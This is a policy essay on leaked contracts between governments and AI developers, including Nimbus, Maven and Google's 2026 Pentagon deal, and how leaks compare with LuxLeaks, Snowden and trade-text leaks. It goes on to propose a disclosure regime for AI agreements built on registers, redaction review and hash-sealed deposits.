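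Outsiders have seen no sign that the contract changed. Google wouldn't say which demands it had accepted, and its spokesperson said "nothing has changed", which was also Google's reply to an earlier leak. The earlier leak, reported by The Intercept (2025), showed that before signing, Google expected to have no way of overseeing how Israel used its tools. *Google and Amazon* (2026), by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that had written to both companies, reports no meaningful action from either. In November 2026 the *Guardian* reported from further leaked documents that the Israeli army had uploaded 3.5 million photos of Palestinians to Amazon's facial recognition service. Arab News' *Millions of Palestinians’ photos uploaded by Israel to Amazon facial recognition platform* still describes the ban on restricting Israel's use as part of the contract. The parties could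 have amended the contract in secret, but a secret change would not have satisfied the critics they were trying to appease.

Microsoft and the two Nimbus companies faced the same customer, the same newspapers and similar protests within a few months, so the contract is a plausible reason for the different outcomes, but not the only one. The August story accused a particular unit of breaking Microsoft's terms, whereas the October story was about what Israel was allowed to do. Microsoft may also have been less willing from the start to give up control. According to the investigation, Amazon and Google reportedly beat Microsoft to the contract partly because they accepted these conditions. If so, the contract partly reflects an existing difference between the companies. Maven ended only because Google didn't renew it, so a better test of the leak will come in 2028, when Nimbus's initial seven-year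 term ends.

### Google's agreement of 2026

In April 2026 news leaked that Google was about to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks. On 27 April about 600 employees, including more than 20 directors and vice presidents, asked chief executive Sundar Pichai to refuse, but Google signed the agreement the same day. The employees had argued that harmful uses of a classified system could happen without their knowing or being able to stop them (Financial Express' *‘We call on you, Sundar’* (2026) prints parts of their letter).

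The public knows some of the agreement's wording from The Information, which cited one unnamed person. The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon* relays that the agreement permits "any lawful government purpose" and says the system is "not intended for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. The agreement gives Google no right to veto lawful operational decisions and requires it to help adjust its safety filters if the government asks. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law and AI, said a phrase like "not intended for" has no legal weight. Yet IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* (2026) reported that the contract "bars" those uses, which would lead someone who read only that article to think the employees had got more than they had.

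Google confirmed that it had amended an existing contract, but said it would provide access only to its commercial models and do no custom work (The Straits Times' *Google allows Pentagon to use its AI in classified military work*). No later report suggests that Google renegotiated the terms.

This leak came before Google signed the agreement, when it could still have withdrawn without breaking a promise, so on timing alone it should have worked better than the 2018 leak. Fortune (2026) compares the two protests and concludes that employees have lost power since Maven. Fewer of them signed this time, although the 2018 letter had weeks to collect names. Google no longer had a published pledge against weapons work that employees could hold it to. OpenAI and xAI had already accepted similar terms, so a refusal would have sent the work to a rival. The government had also just banned Anthropic's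 products because Anthropic insisted on limits. Any of these could explain the different outcome, and several probably contributed.

Google did withdraw from one military project that year or shortly before, a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms. It withdrew after an internal ethics review, according to records that Bloomberg saw, but its official reason was a lack of "resourcing". If the review was the real reason, objections inside Google could still succeed when they stayed private and the project was fairly small.

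Since then, staff who objected have been leaving. Alex Turner's *Why I Left Google DeepMind* describes a failed internal campaign against the deal, during which senior managers insisted that Google wouldn't give in. In June, Collins (2026) reported in *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass’* that a director had left over the contracts. Two DeepMind researchers who had publicly criticised the deal, Sofia Liguori and Andreas Kirsch, resigned in October. If many more follow, the harm to Google could grow slowly, but so far the departures haven't led to any known change in the agreement.

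### Tax rulings after LuxLeaks

Like the AI agreements, Luxembourg's tax rulings were confidential arrangements between a government and a company. A company would explain a planned structure, and the tax office would confirm in advance how it would tax that structure. In November 2014 the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published hundreds of these rulings, which the accounting firm PwC had obtained for more than 340 companies. The documents were genuine, though mostly several years old. The rulings were generally legal in Luxembourg, so the leak exposed what the government had agreed to rather than a broken promise.

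In December 2015 the EU's member states adopted a directive that requires their tax authorities to automatically share information on cross-border tax rulings with each other, starting in January 2017. A French tax official can now learn that Luxembourg has approved a structure that moves profits out of France, and can challenge the French side of it. The public can't read the register of rulings, so journalists still need leaks to learn about them.

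LuxLeaks probably sped up the directive but seems less responsible for the idea behind it. Jean-Claude Juncker, who had been Luxembourg's prime minister for most of the period, had become president of the European Commission only days before publication, and the Commission proposed the directive the following March. But the Commission had begun investigating a Luxembourg ruling for Fiat in June 2014, before the leak, and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, was already working on an exchange of rulings.

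*Effects of Disclosing Tax Avoidance* (Huesecken, Overesch and Tassius, 2018) found that share prices rose on average when companies' tax avoidance was disclosed, perhaps because shareholders were pleased by how well the companies avoided tax. By contrast, O'Donovan, Wagner and Zeume found that the share prices of firms exposed by the Panama Papers in 2016 fell. Those documents came from a law firm that set up secret offshore companies, some of which clients had used for bribery or tax evasion. The comparison suggests that investors dislike legal risk more than embarrassment, so they may not object if an AI developer's leaked contract shows a lawful but unpopular use. Neither study establishes whether the companies gave up the exposed arrangements.

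### Who leaks trade texts

Individual cases can't show what effects leaks usually have. The closest thing to a systematic study is *The Causes and Effects of Leaks in International Negotiations* (Castle and Pelc 2019), which covers 120 leaks from trade talks between 2006 and 2015. It examines whether leakers were trying to get more ambitious commitments (an *offensive* leak) or to limit what their own side had offered (a *defensive* one).

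Most leaks seemed to be defensive. They clustered around new kinds of legal provision, and the majority apparently came from the European Union. They were also more common when the average EU political party was more hostile to economic liberalisation. That correlation is hard to explain if most leaks were accidents, though it doesn't prove who leaked or why.

Castle and Pelc then examined the leak of the trade agreement between Canada and the EU. The same text got more negative coverage when it leaked than when the governments released it. But the leak also came first, when the text was news, and the official release in September 2014 came with a summit and speeches. Even so, a government that expects its agreement to leak has a reason to publish it first.

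The study measures public debate, not the final terms. The two sides did later change the Canadian agreement. In 2016, more than a year after declaring the talks finished, they replaced private arbitration for investors with a permanent tribunal. But campaigners were attacking investor arbitration in several trade deals at once, so this leak was at most part of the reason for the change.

An employee who leaks an AI contract to stop the military from using a model for surveillance is leaking defensively in this sense, because she wants her company to commit to less. AI agreements are also full of new provisions. Castle and Pelc's results therefore suggest that more leaks will come from people who think an agreement goes too far than from people who want the parties to promise more. Someone who thinks 30 days is too short in the hypothetical testing agreement has less to gain from leaking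 it, unless the developer isn't providing even the 30 days.

### How the parties protect the next secret

Companies and governments that fear another leak can write less down, tell fewer people or punish leakers more severely. A leak that informs the public about one agreement could therefore make the next agreement harder to discover.

There is good evidence that companies and governments share information with fewer people after a leak. After the American diplomatic cables leaked in 2010, the State Department disconnected its cable database from the military network that Chelsea Manning had used. After Snowden's leaks, the NSA required two people to be present for some system administration work and announced plans to replace about 90 percent of its system administrators with automated systems. In November 2019, Pichai cut Google's weekly all-staff meetings to monthly ones and cited leaks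 from them as a reason. Employees had used the meetings to challenge executives about projects like Maven, so the change restricted discussion inside the company as well as outside.

However, secrecy was sometimes tight before anything leaked, and in one case a leak helped more officials read what their government was negotiating. When the Canadian trade text came out, officials in Canada's industry department asked the trade negotiators for a full copy, since it was now public. Geist (2016) takes this as a sign that even departments responsible for parts of the agreement had not been kept informed.

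Leakers of tax documents in Europe are better protected than they were before LuxLeaks, but someone who leaks a classified AI annex is not. Luxembourg prosecuted two former PwC employees, Antoine Deltour and Raphaël Halet, for the tax leak and convicted both in 2016. Its highest court later overturned most of Deltour's conviction, and in 2023 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that fining Halet had violated his freedom of expression. In 2019 the EU adopted a law protecting whistleblowers, partly because of scandals like LuxLeaks, but it does not change national rules on classified information.

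Companies have also punished staff. In November 2019 Google fired four employees who had been active in protests, for what it called breaches of its data security rules. It later fired more than 50 over protests against Nimbus, citing "disruptive behavior" (Engadget's *Google reportedly made sure Israel's military had access to its AI tools*). The later dismissals were officially for protesting, not leaking, but they may discourage both. According to Ynet, DeepMind staff told the BBC in October 2026 that many colleagues were afraid to speak because their contracts forbid public criticism of the company. The report does not indicate that Google added these terms in response to leaks.

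Whether people write less down is the hardest of the three to establish, because a missing record may mean that people avoided writing one or that they never needed one. When the cables leaked, Secretary of State Hillary Clinton said the release would not "in any way interfere with American diplomacy", while World Politics Review's *The Realist Prism* predicted within days that it would have a chilling effect on what diplomats told each other. The Federal Reserve transcripts can't settle the question, because they contain only what members said in meetings. In principle, researchers could use cable serial numbers to check whether embassies wrote fewer cables after 2010, although a drop might also reflect a switch to email.

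Governments can also respond by writing contracts so that leaks don't matter, as Israel tried to do with Nimbus. Israeli officials worried that employees or shareholders would press Amazon and Google to withdraw, so they drafted terms to stop the companies from doing so. Unit 8200 reportedly planned to move its data from a supplier that could cut it off to one that had promised not to. If other governments seek similar terms, leaks will gradually shift military work towards companies that have given up the right to respond to them. Google's 2026 agreement, which gives the company no veto over operational decisions, may be an example, though the Pentagon had other reasons to want that clause.

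### The leaks that people forget

People remember Maven because Google backed down. Many other contracts have leaked, received a day of coverage and been forgotten, so a list of famous leaks makes leaking look more effective than it is.

If people remember leaks that led to a change more easily than leaks that didn't, a list made from memory will overstate how often leaks lead to change. Suppose 100 contracts leak, 10 of the leaks lead to a change, and people remember nine of those 10 but only nine of the other 90. Their list would have 18 cases, half of which led to a change, when the true rate is 10 percent. Castle and Pelc reduced this problem by collecting every leak they could find, but their data would still miss any leak that no newspaper or campaign group noticed.

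An employee is also more likely to leak a contract when colleagues are already angry and management looks likely to give way, so some of the changes that follow leaks would have happened anyway.

A third bias, in the opposite direction, is that case lists miss companies that turn down contracts because they fear what would happen if the terms leaked, since these decisions produce no leak and no news story. If these decisions are common, the lists underestimate how much the possibility of leaks affects behaviour. Google's withdrawal from the drone contest might be an example, but the public knows too little about the ethics review to say.

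### Employees, customers, legislators and courts

| Leak | First visible change | Time taken | Main pressure | What the government did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, 2013 | Companies published figures on government requests | About a week for the first figures | Customers, especially abroad | Kept the programme |
| LuxLeaks, 2014 | EU states agreed to exchange rulings | 13 months, and another 13 to take effect | Legislators and other governments | Kept issuing rulings, but now tells other states |
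| Maven, 2018 | Google decided not to renew | About three months | Employees | Continued with other suppliers |
| Unit 8200, 2025 | Microsoft ended some services | 50 days | Employees and legal risk | Reportedly moved the data |
| Nimbus, 2025 | None known after a year | – | Employees and campaigners | Kept using the services |
| Google's classified agreement, 2026 | None known in the terms | – | Employees | Got the agreement |

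Employee pressure is the most common factor in these cases. It was the main force behind the Maven decision and contributed to Microsoft's, and employees are often the people who leak. But it failed in two of the cases in the table. Employees seem to win when their company can make concessions without breaking a contract or losing much business. The 2026 agreement suggests that losing business matters more, because Google was free to refuse but would have had to give up a market that its rivals had already entered.

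Customers can act within days, as OpenAI's did before the company revised its Pentagon agreement in March 2026, but they need a rival to switch to. Foreign customers could also threaten to leave American cloud companies after the Snowden leaks. If every large developer has accepted much the same terms, a customer who objects has no obvious alternative.

Legislators took the longest to act, and they made the clearest changes to what governments themselves do. They brought about the exchange of tax rulings and ended the bulk collection of phone records. Courts rarely acted directly on a leaked document. They mattered more as a threat, as with Microsoft's reported worry about European law, or years later, as when the EU's top court struck down the data transfer agreement. Judges have little basis for acting on a leaked AI agreement that breaks no law.

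In the four cases where a leak exposed an existing arrangement for a government to buy or collect something through companies, the government carried on, with the same company or another one. This is a problem for anyone who hopes leaks will enforce limits on military AI. A leak can make a developer withdraw, but the army then looks for a replacement, which may have promised fewer limits.

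## How a disclosure duty for AI agreements could be designed

When an agreement leaks, the public gets whatever pages the leaker had, usually after the parties have signed. A disclosure duty would let legislators decide in advance which parts become public, who reads the rest and what happens to a party that doesn't file. Existing proposals and laws on related subjects contain many of the elements of such a duty.

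### Proposals for the American testing rules

In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) accepts that reviewing frontier models before release is reasonable, and asks which parts of the review need to be secret. She draws on export control, where the US government has for decades published thresholds, such as encryption key length, so that companies could tell whether the rules applied to them, while keeping its assessment methods classified. It could similarly publish the kinds of cyber capability that trigger a review and keep the tests classified.

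De Mooy also proposes that the government publish yearly figures on how many models it reviewed, how long the reviews took and how they ended. It would give prompt notice, with reasons, whenever it restricted a model. If the reviewing body failed to report, it would have to notify an inspector general or Congress, and repeated failures would end the scheme unless legislators renewed it. The Ethical Tech Project (2026), a nonprofit that De Mooy advises, has published ten similar principles, including a fixed time limit after which the developer may release the model by default.

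Homeland Security News Wire's *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* argues that the government could safely publish its evaluation criteria and its definition of a covered model, and restrict only the details that would help an attacker.

Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* makes the case for more secrecy. It concedes that secret tests of drugs or cars would reassure nobody, but argues that the reviews will probably be useful mainly for giving the government a head start on new capabilities, including offensive cyber capabilities it would want to keep private anyway. This is a good reason to hide findings, but it does little to justify hiding thresholds. The column also suggests that the government may not yet have much of a method to hide, in which case publishing the framework would be more embarrassing than dangerous.

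### Public summaries and private reports

Laws on frontier AI already give the public less information than they give regulators. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model. It also requires them to send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally, but the public has no right to request these summaries. New York's RAISE Act and the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models use a similar split. All three concern what a company knows about its models, and none requires the company to publish what it has promised a government.

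Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, propose giving high-level summaries to the public and sensitive details to auditors and regulators. Some facts, such as which family an unreleased model belongs to, could become public after a short delay. They warn that publication can do harm even when it reveals no trade secret. For example, if a company discloses that it has shifted a lot of computing power to its own AI research, its rivals may feel they have to make the same shift.

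For military AI, Congress has so far mostly asked the defence department to report to it. A 2023 law requires the defence secretary to tell the defence committees within 30 days of changing the department's policy on autonomous weapons, and a 2024 law requires regular reports on which of these weapons the department has approved and deployed. Neither law requires the department to hand over or publish the text of its contracts with developers.

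### Limits on data-centre nondisclosure agreements

Legislators have been much more active on a different kind of secret agreement. Companies that want to build data centres, which house the computers that run AI models, often ask local officials to sign nondisclosure agreements (NDAs) before discussing a site. According to WLRN's *NDAs are hiding data center deals, drawing ire from locals* (2026), two researchers found NDAs in at least 25 of 31 projects they surveyed in Virginia. In one Louisiana parish, at least five state senators and every member of the board that negotiated a $3.6 billion project signed NDAs.

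Legislators in more than a dozen states introduced bills against nondisclosure agreements (NDAs) for data centres, but by 21 August 2026 only Delaware's legislature had passed a data-centre transparency measure (Miller, *US lawmakers push for AI data center transparency with limited success*, 2026). Miller blames opposition from business groups. The Delaware measure may have been *Senate Bill 312* (Delaware General Assembly, 2026), which would ban these NDAs for sites of 100 megawatts or more and was before a Senate committee in May. The New Jersey Senate passed a ban in October (NJTODAY.NEWS, *Senate passes bill to ban secrecy agreements in data center approvals*, 2026). Florida's governor wanted a ban too, but the legislature refused, and the law he signed lets companies keep their plans confidential for a year, according to Creative Loafing Tampa Bay.

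The effect of these bills depends on small differences in wording. An Oklahoma bill, which passed the House 82–0, would stop anyone from *requiring* an official to sign a non-disclosure agreement, but a willing official still could, judging by the clause quoted in OK Energy Today's *State House supports bill to stop data center non-disclosure agreements* (2026). The article itself reports that the bill would prevent the agreements. A broader Pennsylvania bill would bar any data-centre agreement that "otherwise restricts the agency from disclosing information", whatever the parties call it (quoted in Brechner News' *Bills would prohibit secrecy in data center agreements*). Minnesota's bill would bind officials and anyone acting as a municipality's representative, according to FOX 9's *Minnesota data centers*.

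Three bills in Congress would bind different groups. The *No Data Center NDAs Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would cover only members of Congress. The No Harm Data Centers Act would stop courts from enforcing certain NDAs against elected officials (PolicyRisk, *No Harm Data Centers Act*). The *AI Data Center Site Selection Transparency Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would instead require developers to disclose information before they build.

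That last approach is the closest to a disclosure duty. A ban on NDAs allows officials to speak but doesn't require them to. If Congress banned confidentiality terms in CAISI's testing agreements, CAISI could still keep the agreements secret.

The main business objection, which the Minnesota Chamber of Commerce put to legislators, is that landowners raise their prices once they know who is buying. Opponents of the Pennsylvania bill, which passed the state House 171–31, argued that NDAs are optional and that a ban takes control away from local officials (KYW Newsradio). The worry about land prices is reasonable, but it no longer applies once the company has bought the land, so it supports delaying disclosure but not keeping the agreement secret permanently.

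Microsoft voluntarily gave up these NDAs in March 2026, followed by Amazon in October and OpenAI in the week of the November elections (Saxena, 2026, *Nondisclosure Agreements Are Routine. Why Are They Controversial for Data Centers?*). But the pledges don't always cover partners and contractors, and an OpenAI project in Wisconsin still depends on two confidentiality agreements that its partners signed with a state agency. Dropping NDAs also doesn't prevent heavy redaction. In Georgia, a Google agreement with a local water authority was released with page after page blacked out (WSB-TV, 2026, *Amazon, Microsoft and Google pledge more transparency on data center*).

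### Which agreements count, and who files them

A disclosure duty would work better if it depended on an AI agreement's subject rather than its legal form. It could cover any arrangement that gives a government body access to a frontier developer's model or sets limits, agreed between the two, on the model's use. That would include unpaid memoranda, which American law on foreign agreements left out for fifty years, and amendments to agreements, which many mining registers still lack. The duty should also apply when the government gets the model through a contractor. Otherwise the parties could avoid it the way OpenAI's partners avoided the pledge. An ordinary subscription on the developer's published terms could be exempt.

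Side agreements are harder to cover, because officials can't register every email. For understandings like the one about "major" models, the law could require a short signed note and treat it as an amendment.

The agency and the company should each file the agreement separately. If only the agency files, one misplaced folder can keep an agreement off the register, and nobody outside will notice. Each agency could also number its agreements in order, so that a jump from 14 to 16 would prompt someone to ask about 15. A senior person on each side could certify every year that nothing is missing. The State Department refused to ask agencies for a similar confirmation. The company's signature would have legal force, since knowingly lying to a federal agency is a crime.

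### What opens, and when

The reasons for confidentiality are much stronger for some records than for others, so the register could open different records at different times. One possible division is below.

| Who can read it | Testing agreement | Military agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone, within days of signing | Parties, date, days of access, who may publish findings | Parties, date, maximum value, general purpose, limits on use |
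| Legislators and auditors | Test methods, flaws the developer hasn't fixed | Classified annexes and exceptions, records of use |
| Everyone, after a delay | Days of access and outcome once the model is out; scores once any flaws are fixed | Technical annex after about five years, unless still classified |

Records of how the parties carried out an agreement matter at least as much as its terms. Spivack describes a $500 million contract under which the bus manufacturer New Flyer promised Los Angeles more than 50 full-time jobs at $11 to nearly $50 an hour. A labour group already knew about the promise but needed the company's records to check whether it was being kept. New Flyer claimed that the records were trade secrets, and the group spent more than 18 months in court to get many of them. The records showed that many workers had earned no more than $17 an hour early in the contract. The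 group filed a fraud complaint, which New Flyer settled for $7 million without admitting wrongdoing.

### Who checks the redactions

A party that redacts its own documents will tend to redact too much. Spivack found that in one document a West Virginia water company handed over after a chemical spill, someone had covered the utility commission's toll-free number and labelled it "Highly Sensitive Confidential Information".

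SB 53 deals with this partly by making developers describe and justify each redaction, as far as they safely can, and keep the unredacted original for five years. In *Prohibit Trade-Secret Exemptions From Public-Disclosure Laws*, the AI Now Institute proposes a stricter rule for data centres. It lists facts that nobody could withhold as trade secrets, such as water use and the value of tax breaks. A similar list for AI agreements could include how long access lasts, the limits on use and who decides whether someone has broken those limits.

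An independent reviewer would still have to rule quickly on the remaining redactions. The group from the New Flyer case has also sued for records about a subway-car contract in New York, and Spivack writes that the judge had taken no action 27 months after hearing the arguments. A reviewer who had to decide within 30 days would be more useful, even if courts could later overrule the decision. For classified passages, the reviewer would need a security clearance and should not work for the agency that signed the agreement.

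### A sealed deposit

The parties could keep most of an agreement secret and still make it possible to prove later what they signed. They would deposit the signed text with a trusted body, the depository, and publish a *cryptographic hash* of it, which is a short string of characters calculated from the file. A common method, SHA-256, turns "hello world" into 64 characters beginning b94d27b9 and "Hello World" into 64 characters beginning a591a6d4. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash.

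A hash on its own doesn't keep a predictable text secret. A rival that knows the standard wording of a testing agreement and lacks only the number of days could hash a version with each number from 1 to 90 and see which one matches the published hash. The parties can prevent this by adding a secret random value to the file before hashing it. A 256-bit value has about 10^77 possibilities, too many to try.

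The deposit could work like this:

1. The parties sign one final electronic file that includes every annex.
2. They agree on a random value and attach it to the file. Each party calculates the hash separately.
3. Both lodge the file and the random value with the depository, which calculates the hash itself and checks that all three results match.
4. The depository publishes the hash with the parties' names and the date, and seals the file.
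5. When the parties amend the agreement, they repeat the steps and include the previous hash in the new file, so that nobody can later slip in an extra version between two others.

If someone later releases the file and its random value, anyone can recalculate the hash and compare it with the published one. A match shows that the released file is the one the parties lodged on that date.

This would have helped in the dispute over whether OpenAI agreed to "minimal refusal rates" in amendment P00003. If the file that The Intercept received had matched the deposited one, OpenAI could not credibly have denied agreeing to the phrase. A mismatch would have proved less, because scanning the page or changing a single comma is enough to cause one, and the signed version could still have contained the phrase. The depository would therefore also need the power to open the sealed file and answer a narrow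 question, such as whether it contains those words.

The parties could also hash each clause separately, with its own random value, and publish the list of hashes. One party could then release clause 7 and prove that it belongs to the signed agreement while keeping the rest confidential. Readers could tell from the length of the list how many clauses they hadn't seen. This would make partial disclosure harder to fake, but a party could still choose which clauses to release, and an unreleased definition could change what clause 7 means.

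A hash can't reveal an understanding that the parties never wrote down, settle what "major" means if they read the word differently, or show whether the developer handed over the model on time. The parties could also lodge an acceptable-looking text and secretly follow another. A depository that holds every secret AI agreement would be an obvious target for spies. The parties could keep the files themselves and lodge only the hashes, but then either of them could claim to have lost an embarrassing file.

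### The sanction

SB 53 allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.5 percent of a $200 million prototype agreement. A developer that badly wanted to hide a clause might pay the fine. Fining the government is even less useful, because the money only moves between public accounts.

A law could instead deprive an unregistered agreement of legal effect, as Slovakia and the Czech Republic do with public contracts. This might backfire for the military agreement, because the limits on use would lapse with the rest of the contract, and the Pentagon would have a reason not to file if it disliked those limits. A better rule would suspend the developer's right to payment and the government's right to use the model, but keep the limits in force for any use that happened anyway.

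The Utah Legislature's *Data Center Non Disclosure Amendments* (2026) provides a precedent for voiding only part of a deal. As introduced, the bill voids a banned NDA and requires its publication, but leaves the rest of the contract in force. An AI law could similarly void any unregistered side agreement that loosens a registered limit. A developer that granted a secret exception could then withdraw it at any time, so the exception would be less valuable to the Pentagon.

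None of this affects a testing agreement that involves no payment and creates no legal duty. The main benefit of such an agreement to the parties is the right to tell people that testing takes place. The law could remove that benefit by forbidding a developer to mention an unregistered agreement in its marketing or its bids for government work. Congress could also withhold money from the agency, which it has done to the State Department with limited success, or end the programme after repeated failures, as De Mooy suggests.

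### Trying it on a testing agreement

If CAISI and a developer registered the hypothetical testing agreement, anyone could read within days that CAISI gets each major model 30 days before release and can't publish its findings without the developer's consent. The second term may well worry readers more than the first reassures them.

A few months later the developer hands over a model 12 days before launch. The register shows nothing during the test, so rivals can't use it to predict the launch. On launch day CAISI adds a line recording 12 days of access out of 30. Yearly figures of the kind De Mooy proposes could hide the shortfall, because if four other models had the full 30 days, the average would still be 26.4 days.

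Developers would object that such a record invites speculation, because people may assume that a long review found something terrible. CAISI could reduce this by reporting every outcome under one of a few standard categories. De Mooy's suggested categories are proceeding, proceeding with conditions, limited deployment, a delay for more evidence, and restriction. Developers could also stop volunteering their models for testing, and De Mooy points out that an executive order can't force them to take part. Congress could put the filing duty on CAISI, so that a company couldn't get better terms by bargaining for secrecy. Some developers might still choose no testing at all, and nobody knows how much testing would be lost.

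Officials would probably accept a record of dates more easily than publishing findings, because the findings could reveal what they have learned about offensive cyber tools. Transparency advocates would rightly complain that dates don't show the quality of the testing. Thirty days of careless testing would look the same on the register as 30 days of good testing, so an auditor would have to examine the tests themselves.

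### Trying it on a classified deployment

For a military agreement on classified networks, the public entry would list the parties, the maximum value, the general purpose and the limits on use. OpenAI published its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons in early 2026, and a Pentagon official then cited some of that language in public. This weakens any Pentagon objection that an enemy could exploit published limits. The objection is much stronger for exceptions, because if the military may use the model to choose targets in one particular situation, an enemy could benefit from knowing which situation it is.

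The classified exceptions could stay sealed as long as the public entry discloses that they exist. Otherwise the published clause would be accurate but would mislead readers into thinking it had no exceptions. A few deployments may be so sensitive that even their existence has to stay secret. The register could include these in a published total, and their secrecy could require yearly renewal by a congressional committee.

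A developer with strict limits might fear that the Pentagon would use a competitor's weaker limits against it. Disclosure would at least let the developer read those limits, which Anthropic couldn't do when Hegseth compared it with other vendors.

Advocates would have good reason to doubt that telling a committee is enough. Senator Ron Wyden knew for years that the government had a secret interpretation of the law it used to collect Americans' phone records. In 2011 he warned the Senate that people would be stunned and angry when they found out, but he couldn't say what the interpretation was. The public learned of it only from Edward Snowden's leak two years later. A disclosure law could reduce this problem by setting a date for each exception, when the withheld material would become public unless the committee voted to keep it secret.

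The register would not show whether the military kept to the contract's limits. The law could therefore give an inspector general the sealed contract and the records of use, including risk scores like the ones Anthropic couldn't see. It could also require the inspector general to report to the committees any use that seems to break the contract.
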